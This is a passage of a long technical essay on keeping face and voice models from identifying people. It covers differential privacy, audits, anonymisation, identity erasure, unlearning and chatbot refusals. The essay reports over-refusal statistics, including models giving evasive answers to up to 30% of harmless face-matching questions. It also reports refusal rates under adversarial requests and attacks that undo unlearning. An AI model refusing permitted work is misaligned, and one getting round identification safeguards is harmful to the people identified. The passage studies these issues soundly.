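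3. Clip the gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Move the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

If the clipping limit C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) is unchanged. No photograph can change the sum of the clipped gradients by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Clipping probably affects unusual faces most, because pictures that a model fits badly tend to produce large gradients. If Feldman is right that models must memorize rare cases to be accurate, privacy also reduces accuracy most for these faces.

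The developer then calculates the total ε over all steps. In one of Abadi and colleagues' examples, each step uses 1% of the data, σ is 4 and training takes 10,000 steps, so each record is used about 100 times. With δ at one in 100,000, their method gives ε = 1.26, whereas an older one gives 9.34 for the same training. A lower ε can therefore come from a better proof rather than a more private model. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) want researchers to report how they calculated ε for this reason.

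Models that learn by comparing pictures need a further change. CLIP's training compares each picture with every caption in the batch, so one record can affect every gradient. Adding one record to a batch of B could change the sum of the clipped gradients by up to (2B + 1)C, and the noise would have to grow with the batch. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (Li, Gong et al., 2026) divides each batch into random groups of about 16, compares records only within a group, and clips each group's gradient. One record can then change the sum by at most 2C, whatever the batch size.

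### Protecting a person instead of a photograph

Most published guarantees cover a single record rather than a person. If each photograph has a guarantee of ε = 1 and Mary has 75 photographs in the data, the values add up, and her own guarantee is only ε = 75. That allows her photographs to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^75, or about 4 × 10^32, which rules out nothing. This distinction matters because the attack on CLIP by Hintersdorf and colleagues detected people with 75 photographs far more often than people with one.

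*Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026) converts a per-image guarantee into a per-patient one for a model fine-tuned on chest X-rays and their reports. The guarantee per image was ε = 1.99, which is respectable. For a patient with 124 images, ε rose to 247 and the corresponding δ to about 10^103, although δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The paper calls the patient-level guarantee vacuous. The model may leak far less about such a patient than these values allow, but the proof no longer limits how much.

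A developer can protect whole people by combining all of a person's photographs into one update before clipping. Mary can then move the weights no further with 75 photographs than with one. However, the average is noisier because it covers fewer units. A million photographs of 20,000 people provide 20,000 units instead of a million. If each step uses the same share of the units and σ stays the same, the noise in the average is 50 times larger relative to the clipping limit.

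*Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xu, Collins and colleagues, 2022) applied person-level protection to face recognition at Google. The usual training method gives each person a list of numbers in the final layer, so with a million people and 128 numbers each, this layer alone has 128 million parameters that need noise. Xu and colleagues put people into random groups, gave each group a temporary final layer, and shared only the updates to the rest of the network. This also keeps the per-person lists, which are in effect templates of the training subjects, out of the released model.

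They conclude that ε below 4 is possible with at most a 5% drop in performance if millions of people take part. Their largest face collection had about 99,000 identities, all with computer-generated faces, so the result for millions is an extrapolation. It is plausible because the same noise matters less when more people contribute.

### Whose photographs are they?

Person-level protection requires knowing which records contain each person's data. Xu and colleagues define a user as the owner of a set of images. That definition works for selfies, but it would not have worked for Clayton Zellmer, who never used Facebook and appeared in his friends' photographs. If ten friends had uploaded pictures of him and each friend's account had a guarantee of ε = 1, his guarantee would have been ε = 10.

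*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data with differential privacy, considers counting everyone who appears in a picture as one of the picture's users. It warns that identifying them may be impossible, or may require face recognition, which has privacy problems of its own. Errors in identification also weaken the guarantee. If the software fails to link five of Mary's photographs to the rest of hers, the procedure treats those five as other people's, and her real ε is higher than the reported one.

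*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for developers who have a list of the people in each picture. The developer keeps only a subset of the data in which nobody appears more than a fixed number of times, k. The privacy proof then allows any k examples to change at once, as *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) describes. A simple method that adds examples greedily did about as well as more elaborate ones in most of the 2025 paper's tests. Group photographs are harder to include under this rule, because a class picture counts toward the limit for each of 30 children.

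Recordings raise the same problem. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (2026) studied the release of speech in which a donor's voice replaces the speaker's. One version chose a donor separately for each recording and tended to pick donors who sounded like the speaker. The same few donors therefore recurred across a speaker's recordings, which revealed that those recordings came from one person. In the strictest test, a speaker recogniser's equal error rate fell to about 26%, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing one donor per speaker kept the rate close to 50%, but required knowing who was speaking in every recording.

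### Accuracy with privacy

The table shows how much accuracy two recent methods lost. Mokhtari and colleagues trained classifiers to grade diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs and scored them by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50%. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on photographs of pedestrians with written descriptions and measured how often the model ranked the right description for a photograph in its top ten.

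| Model | Training data | Unit protected | ε = 1 | ε = 8 or 10 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, Mokhtari and colleagues | 35,126 images | one image | 69.3% | 80.8% (ε = 8) | 83.6% |
| Pedestrians, Li and colleagues | 190,916 picture–text pairs | one pair | 55.8% | 65.9% (ε = 10) | 87.9% |

The loss of about three points on eye disease at ε = 8 is relative to the same network trained without privacy, not to the best published result without privacy on this dataset, which is 95.1%. Mokhtari and colleagues also found that methods which helped on the small pictures in CIFAR-10 often did not help on medical images, so progress on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of how well private training would work on faces.

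Models have also been trained on web-scale data at similar values of ε. *Bodhi VLM* (2026) cites two image models trained at ε = 8 on pictures from the LAION collections. ViP classified 55.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and its successor DP-Cap, which learned by writing captions, classified 65.8% correctly.

Many of the better results under differential privacy depend on earlier training without it. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), models for five chest X-ray datasets scored between 50% and 57% at ε ≤ 9 when they started from random weights, which is little better than guessing. Models that started from weights trained on ImageNet scored between 61% and 79%, compared with 76% to 88% without differential privacy.

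Such starting data, which researchers call "public", also includes photographs of real people. Li and colleagues began with CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions collected online, and their proof does not cover the people in those pictures. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues likewise note that their ε covers only the fine-tuning. A company could truthfully advertise ε = 1 for a model that had memorized portraits in an earlier stage of training. To judge such a claim, a person needs to know which stage used their data.

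### Limits on reconstruction

The same inequality limits copying. Let p be the chance that an attacker produces an acceptable copy of Mary's photograph from a model trained without it, using everything else the attacker knows. With a model trained on the photograph,

chance of an acceptable copy ≤ e^ε × p + δ.

If p is one in a million and δ is negligible, the chance is at most 0.3% at ε = 8 and 2.2% at ε = 10. Neither value usefully limits how often a membership test with a 1% false positive rate can correctly detect that someone took part. An ε too large to hide whether someone took part can therefore still make it unlikely that their picture is copied. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes turned this kind of reasoning into a formal definition in 2022, and Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle derived tighter limits for training with clipped gradients and noise in 2023.

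Choosing p is difficult. An attacker who already has another picture from the same session might produce a close copy one time in a hundred without the model, and ε = 8 then guarantees nothing. Duplicates also undo the protection, because a picture with 100 copies, each protected at ε = 1, is protected only at ε = 100. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports that most of the images it extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 copies in the training data.

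*Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders* (2024) tested reconstruction on a model trained on 1,979 speakers. From the leaked parameters of a model trained without privacy, the researchers recovered a training recording almost perfectly. With privacy at ε below 10, the reconstruction did not resemble the recording. This failed attack is encouraging, and in this case it is better evidence than the formal guarantee, because δ was 0.001, about two divided by the number of speakers. A procedure that published each speaker's data with a probability of one in a thousand would satisfy that δ and expose two speakers on average.

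### Checking the claimed ε

A proof of privacy applies to the procedure on paper, while the company runs code. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out that errors in either can make a claimed ε false. An audit looks for such errors by attacking the model. Rearranging the inequality for membership tests gives

ε ≥ log((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

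The attack by Carlini and colleagues that detected 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% would imply an ε of at least log(84) ≈ 4.4, apart from sampling error. They did not claim that their models were private, but a company that claimed ε = 1 and got this result would have made a mistake somewhere.

Measuring these rates used to require training a model many times. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a method that needs only one run. The method randomly includes or excludes each of many examples, and an auditor then guesses which ones the model trained on. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the auditor can expect to guess correctly for at most 73% of the examples. If the auditor gets 900 out of 1,000 right, the true ε is probably around log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 or more.

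A low audit result is harder to interpret because the attack may be weak. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) obtained higher values of ε from image classifiers by using a better membership attack. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* discusses evidence that single-run audits of some algorithms underestimate ε no matter how much data the auditor has.

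Some numbers that look like audit results are even less informative. *Picture the Epsilon* (Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues, 2026) examined ways of calculating an "epsilon" from how well embeddings separate two people. In one test, every identity had exactly the same distribution of outputs, so the true ε was 0. Two of the methods still gave large values, and another calculation often returned infinity. The paper recommends choosing the classifier and its threshold on one part of the data, then measuring its errors on held-out data. If the resulting lower limit on ε exceeds the claimed value, the claim is false; otherwise, the audit is inconclusive. Certifying the claim therefore requires both the proof and evidence that the company followed the procedure.

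### Mary's data and Mary's face

Dwork explains the purpose of differential privacy with the example of Mary, who smokes. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, which raises Mary's insurance premiums but also leads her to join a programme to stop smoking. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she had taken part in the study, and differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from taking part.

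A face recogniser's finding is a set of features that distinguish one face from another. An ε of exactly 0 for everyone would mean the model had learned nothing from the data, but a network trained on millions of people could learn these features while depending very little on any one person. Even if Mary is one of those people and her ε is practically 0, anyone who has the network and her staff portrait can still match the portrait to a snapshot of her taken in the street.

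People who were never in the training data already have the best protection differential privacy can offer, because removing their data would change nothing. AdaFace still matched over 99% of genuine pairs among such people. Differential privacy can at best put people who are in the training data in the same position.

Differentially private training can even improve a model's ability to pick people out. Before Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, it ranked the right description of a pedestrian in its top ten for 15.5% of photographs. After training at ε = 1, it did so for 55.8%. The model may rely mostly on clothing, but it would still help someone searching with a witness's description.

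Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried to match chest X-rays to the patients' reports. They narrowed the candidates by sex, age band and type of X-ray view, then kept each model's 100 most confident matches. On one collection, about 22% of these matches were correct for the published model, about 47% for the privately fine-tuned version, and about 63% for a version fine-tuned without privacy. They chose the final versions of the two fine-tuned models by different rules, so the gap between 47% and 63% may not come from the noise added for privacy. They also explain that matching X-rays outside the fine-tuning data does not breach the guarantee, which limits only the influence of each image in that data.

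The noise often makes recognition worse, but the size of that loss is not guaranteed, and developers work to reduce it. Xu and colleagues consider a drop within 5% a success.

Dwork's distinction makes sense for medicine, where society wants the general finding and tries to protect the participants. With a face recogniser, the general finding is how to recognise faces, which is what a passer-by has reason to fear. Differential privacy is therefore the wrong guarantee for someone who wants to walk down a street unrecognised, though I don't think this is a flaw in it.

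### Coverage of the four senses

Differential privacy most directly limits membership disclosure. It also limits reproduction, because it restricts how much a model can copy from its training data. It protects only people in the training data, and a person with many photographs there needs a person-level guarantee. It does not prevent a generator from producing a new face that happens to look like Mary.

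Differential privacy offers partial protection against a model naming someone. If a model trained without Mary's data would pick her name from a list of 1,000 about once in 1,000 attempts, a person-level guarantee of ε = 1 limits the rate to at most about 0.27%, plus δ, when her data are included. For this limit to hold, the guarantee must count every captioned picture of her as her data, whoever uploaded it. It also doesn't prevent a chatbot from reading her name in a caption or finding it through a web search.

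The guarantee does not cover matching. A company could instead apply differential privacy to the gallery by adding noise to the similarity scores that a search returns, as *ScoreShield* proposes. But a search is useful only if its result depends strongly on whether a particular person's template is there, which a small ε prevents. At ε = 1, if a search reports Mary 1% of the time when somebody else's template is in her place, it can report her at most 2.7% of the time when her own is there. In *ScoreShield*'s tests, accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild fell from 99.8% to 89.5% even at ε = 100, which is far too large to guarantee anyone in the gallery much privacy. The noise also does not protect anyone from the gallery's owner, who can read the scores before adding it.

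## Taking identity out of the data or the model

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from any one person, but still lets it learn how faces differ. A developer who wants a model that cannot match or name people has to remove the information that distinguishes them, either from the pictures and recordings before training or from the model itself.

### Blurring faces before training

Only three of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet challenge are kinds of people, but many of its pictures contain faces. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) found 562,626 faces in 17% of the 1.4 million pictures. They located the faces with Amazon's software, had crowd workers correct the results, and trained a range of networks on pictures with the faces blurred. Blurring lowered the share of pictures with the right label among a network's top five guesses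 by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Covering the faces with grey lowered it by 0.7 points.

Covering faces with a grey patch protects the people in the pictures well, because a model cannot reproduce a face that no training picture shows. Blurring removes only part of the information. Both methods depend on finding every face. In 20 categories chosen because detectors do badly on them, the software missed about two faces per 50 pictures, and about one per 50 remained after workers corrected its output. The protection also fails if the developer starts from weights trained on the original pictures.

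A model trained this way can still learn about faces later. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned networks trained on obscured faces to label facial attributes in ordinary portraits, and they did about as well as networks that had seen faces from the start. The researchers did not test whether the networks could match people, but anyone with the weights could try to train them to do so on photographs sorted by person.

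Anonymisation reduces accuracy more when people are the subject of the task. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, trained models to locate people's joints and tested them on unaltered pictures. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 65.2 to 53.5 when the training pictures had blurred faces, probably because the models had learned to treat blur as a sign of a person. It fell to 60.6 with computer-generated faces and to 15.6 with computer-generated bodies. On driving footage, where most people appear tiny, altering faces made almost no difference.

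Newer generators may reduce the loss of accuracy on simpler tasks. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that training a model on pictures in which its method had replaced the people did not make the model less accurate at detecting people.

### How often people remain recognisable

In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) tested how well several methods hide people in video. They took pictures of a person from the start of an original clip and searched for that person in the later parts of up to 50 anonymised clips. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. Their own method replaces each person with an invented one who performs the same action. The last column compares a classifier's judgement of the action before and after anonymisation, with 100% meaning no change.

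| What the method changes | Found by body and clothing | Found by face | Found by gait | Action preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 98% | 83% | – |
| Face replaced | 98% | 22% | 77% | 86% |
| Whole person blurred | 79% | 68% | 62% | 56% |
| Whole person replaced | 25% | 5% | 43% | 61% |
| Whole person covered in grey | 6% | 4% | 21% | 45% |

Replacing the face did nothing to stop recognition by body and clothing. Replacing the whole person worked much better, but many people could still be recognized by their movements, which the method has to preserve to preserve the action. A person's gait is visible even in a grey silhouette. The search was easier than one across different days because each person wore the same clothes throughout a clip, and there were only 50 candidates.

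People who know the person pictured have further clues. *ReGenHuman* (2026), which proposes another whole-body method, notes that replacing a face leaves tattoos and the background intact. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a 73% drop in automated re-identification but notes that acquaintances may still recognise someone by their pose and build.

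Many methods do not hide the face from current recognition software. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied 12 methods to 99,928 photographs of 2,069 people and checked whether face recognisers still matched each altered picture to its original. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, three methods hid 93% to 96% of faces, seven hid at most 27%, and two hid none. Two of the three successful methods mislead recognisers with small changes to the pixels, so a person could probably still recognise the face. The third, CIAGAN, replaces the face but preserved expressions much less well than the other two.

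An attacker can also train a recogniser on anonymised pictures. *StablePrivacy* (2026) explicitly excludes such attackers from its tests. *MIRAGE* (2026), a system for hiding bystanders from smart glasses, includes them because testing with a fixed recogniser can greatly underestimate how much identifying information remains. Some methods keep the identity in the picture on purpose. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) describes one that lets the holder of a secret key restore the original face.

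### Altered voices

Voice researchers have tested their anonymisers against stronger attackers for longer. These anonymisers make a recording sound like someone else while keeping the words, and the attacker trains a speaker recogniser on recordings that the same anonymiser has altered. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), 11 teams attacked seven anonymisers, and the best attacks cut the equal error rate by 25% to 44% compared with the organisers' own attack. The anonymisers were the same, so earlier tests had overestimated the protection.

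Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026), in *VoxAnon*, tested four attackers on three anonymisers. The equal error rate was 1% to 4% on original speech and 18% to 31% on anonymised speech, where random guessing would give 50%. They also cite evidence that a speaker's choice of words can reveal who is talking, even when the voice is changed. To limit this effect, they compared recordings from videos with dissimilar content.

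The risk also depends heavily on the amount of speech, which these averages don't show. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026), attackers tried to link 4,949 speakers to earlier recordings, from pools of 21 to 22,024 candidates. They almost never succeeded for most speakers when they had one altered utterance per speaker, but with five they linked most speakers correctly in all 55 attempts. An anonymiser that protects a single voice message may therefore give little protection to someone who sends many.

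Speech involves the same trade-off between hiding identity and keeping the data useful. According to *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), transcribing a recording and having a synthetic voice read the text hides the speaker well but loses much of the emotion. Converting the voice directly keeps more emotion but hides the speaker less.

Even perfectly anonymised data would mainly protect the people in the data. A developer could go further and train only on faces of invented people, provided the generator that creates them does not leak the real faces it was trained on. But the resulting model can still match faces of real people who were not in its training data. To prevent that, the developer has to change what the model learns about faces.

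### Training against an identity classifier

Adversarial training sets two networks against each other. Suppose an encoder E turns a photograph x into an embedding, from which a classifier C predicts the age y. A third network, the adversary D, tries to work out from the same embedding which person s is in the photograph. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, give the objective as

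choose E and C to minimise, while D maximises, the average of γ · log P(s | E(x)) − log P(y | E(x)).

The first term is large when the adversary identifies the person, and the second is small when the classifier predicts the age correctly. The number γ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to hide identity. If training goes well, the encoder produces embeddings that reveal age but make it hard for the adversary to identify the person.

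Training a model against an adversary that tries to identify people guarantees only that this one adversary did badly on the people in the training data. Song and Shmatikov tested this method on a network that classified people as men or women, using photographs of 500 people. They trained a new attacker to identify people from the network's embeddings. Always guessing the person who appeared most often would be right 1.4% of the time.

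| Model | Gender correct | Person correctly identified | After the recovery attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.8% | 33.7% | – |
| Adversarial training | 97.9% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Penalty on estimated information | 97.7% | 10.6% | 16.4% |

The recovery attack trained another network to convert the censored embeddings into ones that were easier to read. It did better on the adversarially trained model than the simple attack did on the ordinary one, so the training had mostly made the information harder to find. The penalty in the last row removed more of it. The experiment used small networks and low-resolution pictures, and better methods may now exist, but it shows why a developer cannot assume the information is gone because the adversary used in training failed to find it.

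An attacker with the weights can also bypass the censored final embedding by attaching a new classifier to an earlier layer. When Song and Shmatikov censored an early layer at moderate strength, this attack lost most of its advantage over training a new network, and the model's accuracy at predicting gender fell by less than three points. Censoring the first layer at full strength reduced gender accuracy to the level of guessing.

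Strangers are a harder problem because the adversary needs labelled examples of what it should detect. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and found that the embeddings revealed the race of new faces almost as well as when the training faces were of mixed races. A developer could instead train the adversary to tell whether two photographs show the same person. This might also work for strangers, but it would need its own tests. Song and Shmatikov concluded that regulators should focus on how people apply models, which is in effect an argument for a purpose test.

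### What linear erasure proves

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, offer a proof instead of a contest. Their method changes embeddings so that no linear predictor can use them to detect a chosen concept, such as a person's sex. A linear predictor multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Belrose and colleagues prove that such predictors learn nothing useful exactly when every group has the same average embedding. Their formula achieves this with the smallest possible change:

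r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes those differences.

"Nothing useful" here means that the best linear predictor does no better than one that ignores the embedding, under any convex loss, which includes the usual measures for training classifiers. Suppose Anna's photographs have embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often, and Ben's have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But the product of the two numbers is always 1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, so it identifies them every time. Even a linear rule can beat guessing if it is scored by how often it is right. Answering "Anna" when the numbers add up to more than 1, and "Ben" otherwise,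 is right three times in four.

Identity also has many more groups than sex does. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two values. For 100 people it removes up to 99, which would leave at least 413 directions in a 512-number embedding for telling other people apart. With more than 512 people, their averages will usually differ in every direction, and LEACE then gives everyone the same embedding. This would prevent identification but make the embeddings useless. The paper also examines concepts that remain detectable within subgroups. For example, men and women could have the same average embedding overall but different averages among people who are smiling.

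The proof covers only the embeddings the formula produces. Someone with the weights can read the concept from an earlier layer unless the developer erases it from every layer, as Belrose and colleagues do for language models.

### Making a model forget a person

Unlearning removes the effect of certain training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For people in vision-language models, the aim is often narrower. The method in *Where Identity Lives* (2026) uses a face image of each person to be forgotten and questions about them, such as where they live. It changes the weights so that the model stops revealing the answers but can still process pictures.

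This promise covers only naming people on the list and giving personal facts about them. The model could presumably still compare two photographs of the same person, because that is part of processing pictures. A drawback of the list is that anyone who wants the model to forget them has to supply a photograph or let the company find one.

Tests suggest that even this narrow promise is fragile. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found that current methods can suppress direct answers while leaving associations that still let the model identify the person. A model that no longer names a man from his photograph might still connect his face to his band, and the band to his name. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a very light attack undid more than 80% of one method's effect. Some other methods appeared to improve under attack, possibly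 because the damaged models could no longer answer yes-or-no questions reliably, so a test of forgetting also has to check that the model still works.

Retraining without the person's data gives a stronger guarantee, but only that those data no longer influence the model, so a retrained recogniser could still match the person's face.

### A limit that covers every attack

A guarantee that a model's embeddings cannot identify people would have to cover every method of extracting information from the embeddings. Information theory provides a way to state such a guarantee. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so singling out one of N equally likely people takes log₂ N bits, which is about 20 bits for a million people and 33 for the world's eight billion.

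Suppose an embedding carries at most I bits, on average, about which of N equally likely people is in the picture. Someone who sees it is still uncertain by at least log₂ N − I bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result, states that a method with probability P of naming the right person leaves at most 1 + (1 − P) · log₂ N bits of uncertainty. Combining the two gives

P ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ N.

With a million people and I = 5, the limit is 6 / 19.9, or about 30%. This limit holds whatever method or computing power the attacker uses, as long as they have only the embedding.

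The limit for 5 bits is as high as 30% because I is an average over pictures. If every picture revealed equally much, 5 bits would narrow a million people down to about 31,000. But an embedding that identifies the person exactly in a quarter of pictures and reveals nothing in the rest also carries about 5 bits. A certificate in this form could therefore leave some people fully exposed.

Counting the possible outputs gives a stronger limit. If a model can produce only K different outputs, an attacker can link each one to at most one person, and so can name at most K people correctly. The chance of success is at most K / N. An output with 32 possible values carries at most 5 bits, so the two limits are easy to compare.

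| Equally likely people | Bits needed to single one out | Highest success rate if I = 5 | Highest success rate with 32 possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.3 | no limit | no limit |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 60% | 3.2% |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 30% | 0.003% |
| 8 billion | 32.9 | 18% | 0.0000004% |

A camera that releases no pictures and reports only one of seven expressions could be certified to limit how much it reveals about identity, because each report has only seven possible values. The limit weakens with repeated use, since ten reports about the same person have about 282 million possible combinations, although in practice they would reveal far less than that number suggests. Neither limit applies to someone who has the photograph, because they can run a different recogniser on it.

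### Why the limit is hard to prove for a large network

An embedding of 512 numbers, each 32 bits long, could carry 16,384 bits, so counting possible outputs gives no useful limit on how much it could reveal about a person. The developer would have to show that almost none of this capacity encodes identity. Song and Shmatikov call full independence between an embedding and a sensitive attribute "intractable to measure in practice", so developers use estimates instead.

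A successful attack gives only a lower bound on the identity information in an embedding, while a guarantee needs an upper bound. Rearranging Fano's inequality gives the lower bound as I ≥ P · log₂ N − 1. If the 500 people in the gender experiment were equally likely to appear, the simple attack on the adversarially trained model would imply at least 1.7 bits, and the recovery attack on the same embeddings would imply at least 2.6. A better attack could raise the figure again, and no number of failed attacks would establish a maximum. Belrose and colleagues make the same point about classifiers in general, that what one family of classifiers can predict is only a lower bound on the information present.

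A developer could obtain a provable maximum by adding noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, each number in the embedding carries at most

½ · log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits. To keep all 512 numbers below 5 bits in total, the noise variance would have to be about 73 times the signal variance. This limit counts all information, including age and expression, so the developer would lose those too. Each further picture of the same person, with fresh noise, would also add up to 5 bits.

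### Tasks that can do without identity

How much removing identity reduces a model's usefulness depends on what the model is for. Recognising objects hardly requires faces, as the ImageNet experiment shows. Counting the people in one picture does not require telling them apart either. But a shop that wants to count different visitors over a day has to match each person against those it has already counted.

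It is less clear how well expression can be separated from identity. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the two successful methods that changed only pixels scored 0.74 and 0.79 for preserving expression, on a scale where 1 means no change, while CIAGAN scored 0.53. A model can probably recognize a broad smile without information about whose face it is. A slight frown may be harder, because some people's faces look that way at rest.

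Other products need identity to work. A video generator must keep a character's face the same from scene to scene, and an audiobook generator must keep the narrator's voice steady for hours. Meeting software that attributes remarks to speakers must tell the speakers apart. If a generator's output lets someone pick the right face from a million 90% of the time, the model must carry at least 17 bits of information about that face, by Fano's inequality.

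Even tools that anonymise faces can depend on face recognition. *HYDRO* (2026) uses an identity encoder to compute an embedding of the original face, then reverses the embedding's sign to steer the new face away from the original.

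## Refusals, access limits and outside testing

If a provider cannot remove a model's ability to identify people without ruining the model, it can leave the ability in place and try to stop people from using it. Chatbot companies mostly handle faces and voices this way. The safeguards are part of the service, so a guarantee based on them holds only while people use the model through that service.

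### How providers restrict identification

The first safeguard is refusal training. After the main training, the developer adds examples in which someone asks who is in a photograph, and rewards answers that give no name. This makes the model likely to refuse, but it does not necessarily remove what the model has learned about faces.

In 2023, OpenAI published a system card, the safety report that a developer releases with a model, for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. OpenAI reported that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. The tests used photographs of public figures and of the company's own employees. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* listed speaker identification among the risks of a model that could listen. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify a person by voice, but still to identify famous quotations from their words.

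Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes filters for voice models that run throughout a conversation and can interrupt an answer or end the call. Testers also tried to make these models identify speakers, but the card's account of the tests gives no failure rate. For its newest flagship models, OpenAI also checks for abuse after it has happened. By then a user may already have learned someone's name, but the provider can close the user's account.

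Usage policies restrict what customers may do. *Vision*, Anthropic's current guide to sending pictures to its chatbot Claude, states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images" and refuses to do so. "Cannot" here refers to a rule and a trained behaviour, and does not show whether Claude would recognise the face without them. Other companies set other rules. In 2025, some Gemini and Qwen models readily named a famous couple whom OpenAI's and Anthropic's models declined to name.

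A usage policy may do little if it isn't enforced. Christopher Gatlin spent about two years in jail after police in St. Louis identified him from a grainy, distant image of a masked suspect. According to ID Tech Wire's *Facial Recognition*, he blames a false match by Amazon's Rekognition service, and in August 2026 he named Amazon Web Services as a defendant in his lawsuit. Amazon says its terms prohibit police from using the service for criminal investigations. If Gatlin is right, those terms did not prevent the search, though they may affect who is liable for it.

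A provider can also vary the safeguards by customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and is open only to vetted users. A provider could use the same arrangement to let missing-person investigators identify people from their faces. Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. Refusals therefore protect people from a provider's customers, but not from the provider itself or from someone who steals the weights.

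### How often chatbots refuse

OpenAI's (2025) system card for its o3 and o4-mini models gives separate scores for requests to identify a person in a picture. Both models, and the older o1, refused every ordinary request. On adversarial requests, which testers wrote to get around the refusals, o3 refused 95%, o4-mini 88% and o1 77%. Refusals can therefore fail when someone deliberately tries to get around them.

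The card does not give the number of requests behind these scores. Another category in the card, extremist propaganda, had only 30. If a perfect score came from 30 requests, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

How often a model responds harmlessly depends partly on the instructions it is given. According to Anthropic's 2026 figures, 94.7% of Fable 5.1's responses to harmful requests were harmless when the model had no instructions from Anthropic, compared with 99.5% when it had the instructions Anthropic adds in its own app. The weights were the same in both cases. A company that builds its own product on the model does not automatically get those instructions. The figures are averages across 16 policy areas, so they do not measure how often Claude identifies someone from a face. In longer conversations without the added instructions, the model did worse than its predecessor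 on requests about tracking and surveillance.

### The cost in harmless requests

Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive topics without the added instructions, and 0.3% of them with the instructions. Models can avoid questions about people in pictures much more often. In *MMPB*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave each of 23 models a few pictures or a description of a person, then asked questions such as whether that person appeared in a new photograph. In the worst case, a model gave evasive answers to 2,237 of 7,501 questions, or 30%.

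That count is approximate. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "Unknown", so they may have counted some honest uncertainty as refusal. They did not count replies that described the picture without answering the question, and such replies had become more common in a newer version of Claude.

A blind user might ask such a question to find out whether her daughter is in a picture. Answering it requires matching a face against a single reference face, and a stalker could send the same pictures with the same words. The provider usually can't tell the two users apart. It can answer both if it has promised only not to name people, but it must refuse both if it has also promised not to match faces.

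### What refusals hide

When Kim and colleagues tested the openly available model InternVL2.5-78B, one of its answers was "I can't identify or recognize people in images." Such an answer is not evidence of what the model can do or why it refused, because a model produces explanations the same way it produces other answers, and developers train it on the wording of refusals. InternVL2.5-78B was the only model in its family with a public web chatbot, and the researchers suspect that its developer had added safety measures for that reason.

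A model's accuracy on the questions it does answer is more informative. For *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 40 people, made pictures and documents about each, and asked models to work out which items belonged to the same person. The table gives results for five of the more than 50 models they tested.

| Model | Refused | Correct, counting refusals as wrong | Correct when it answered |
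|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 46% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 83% | 87% |
| Llama 4 | 0% | 84% | 85% |
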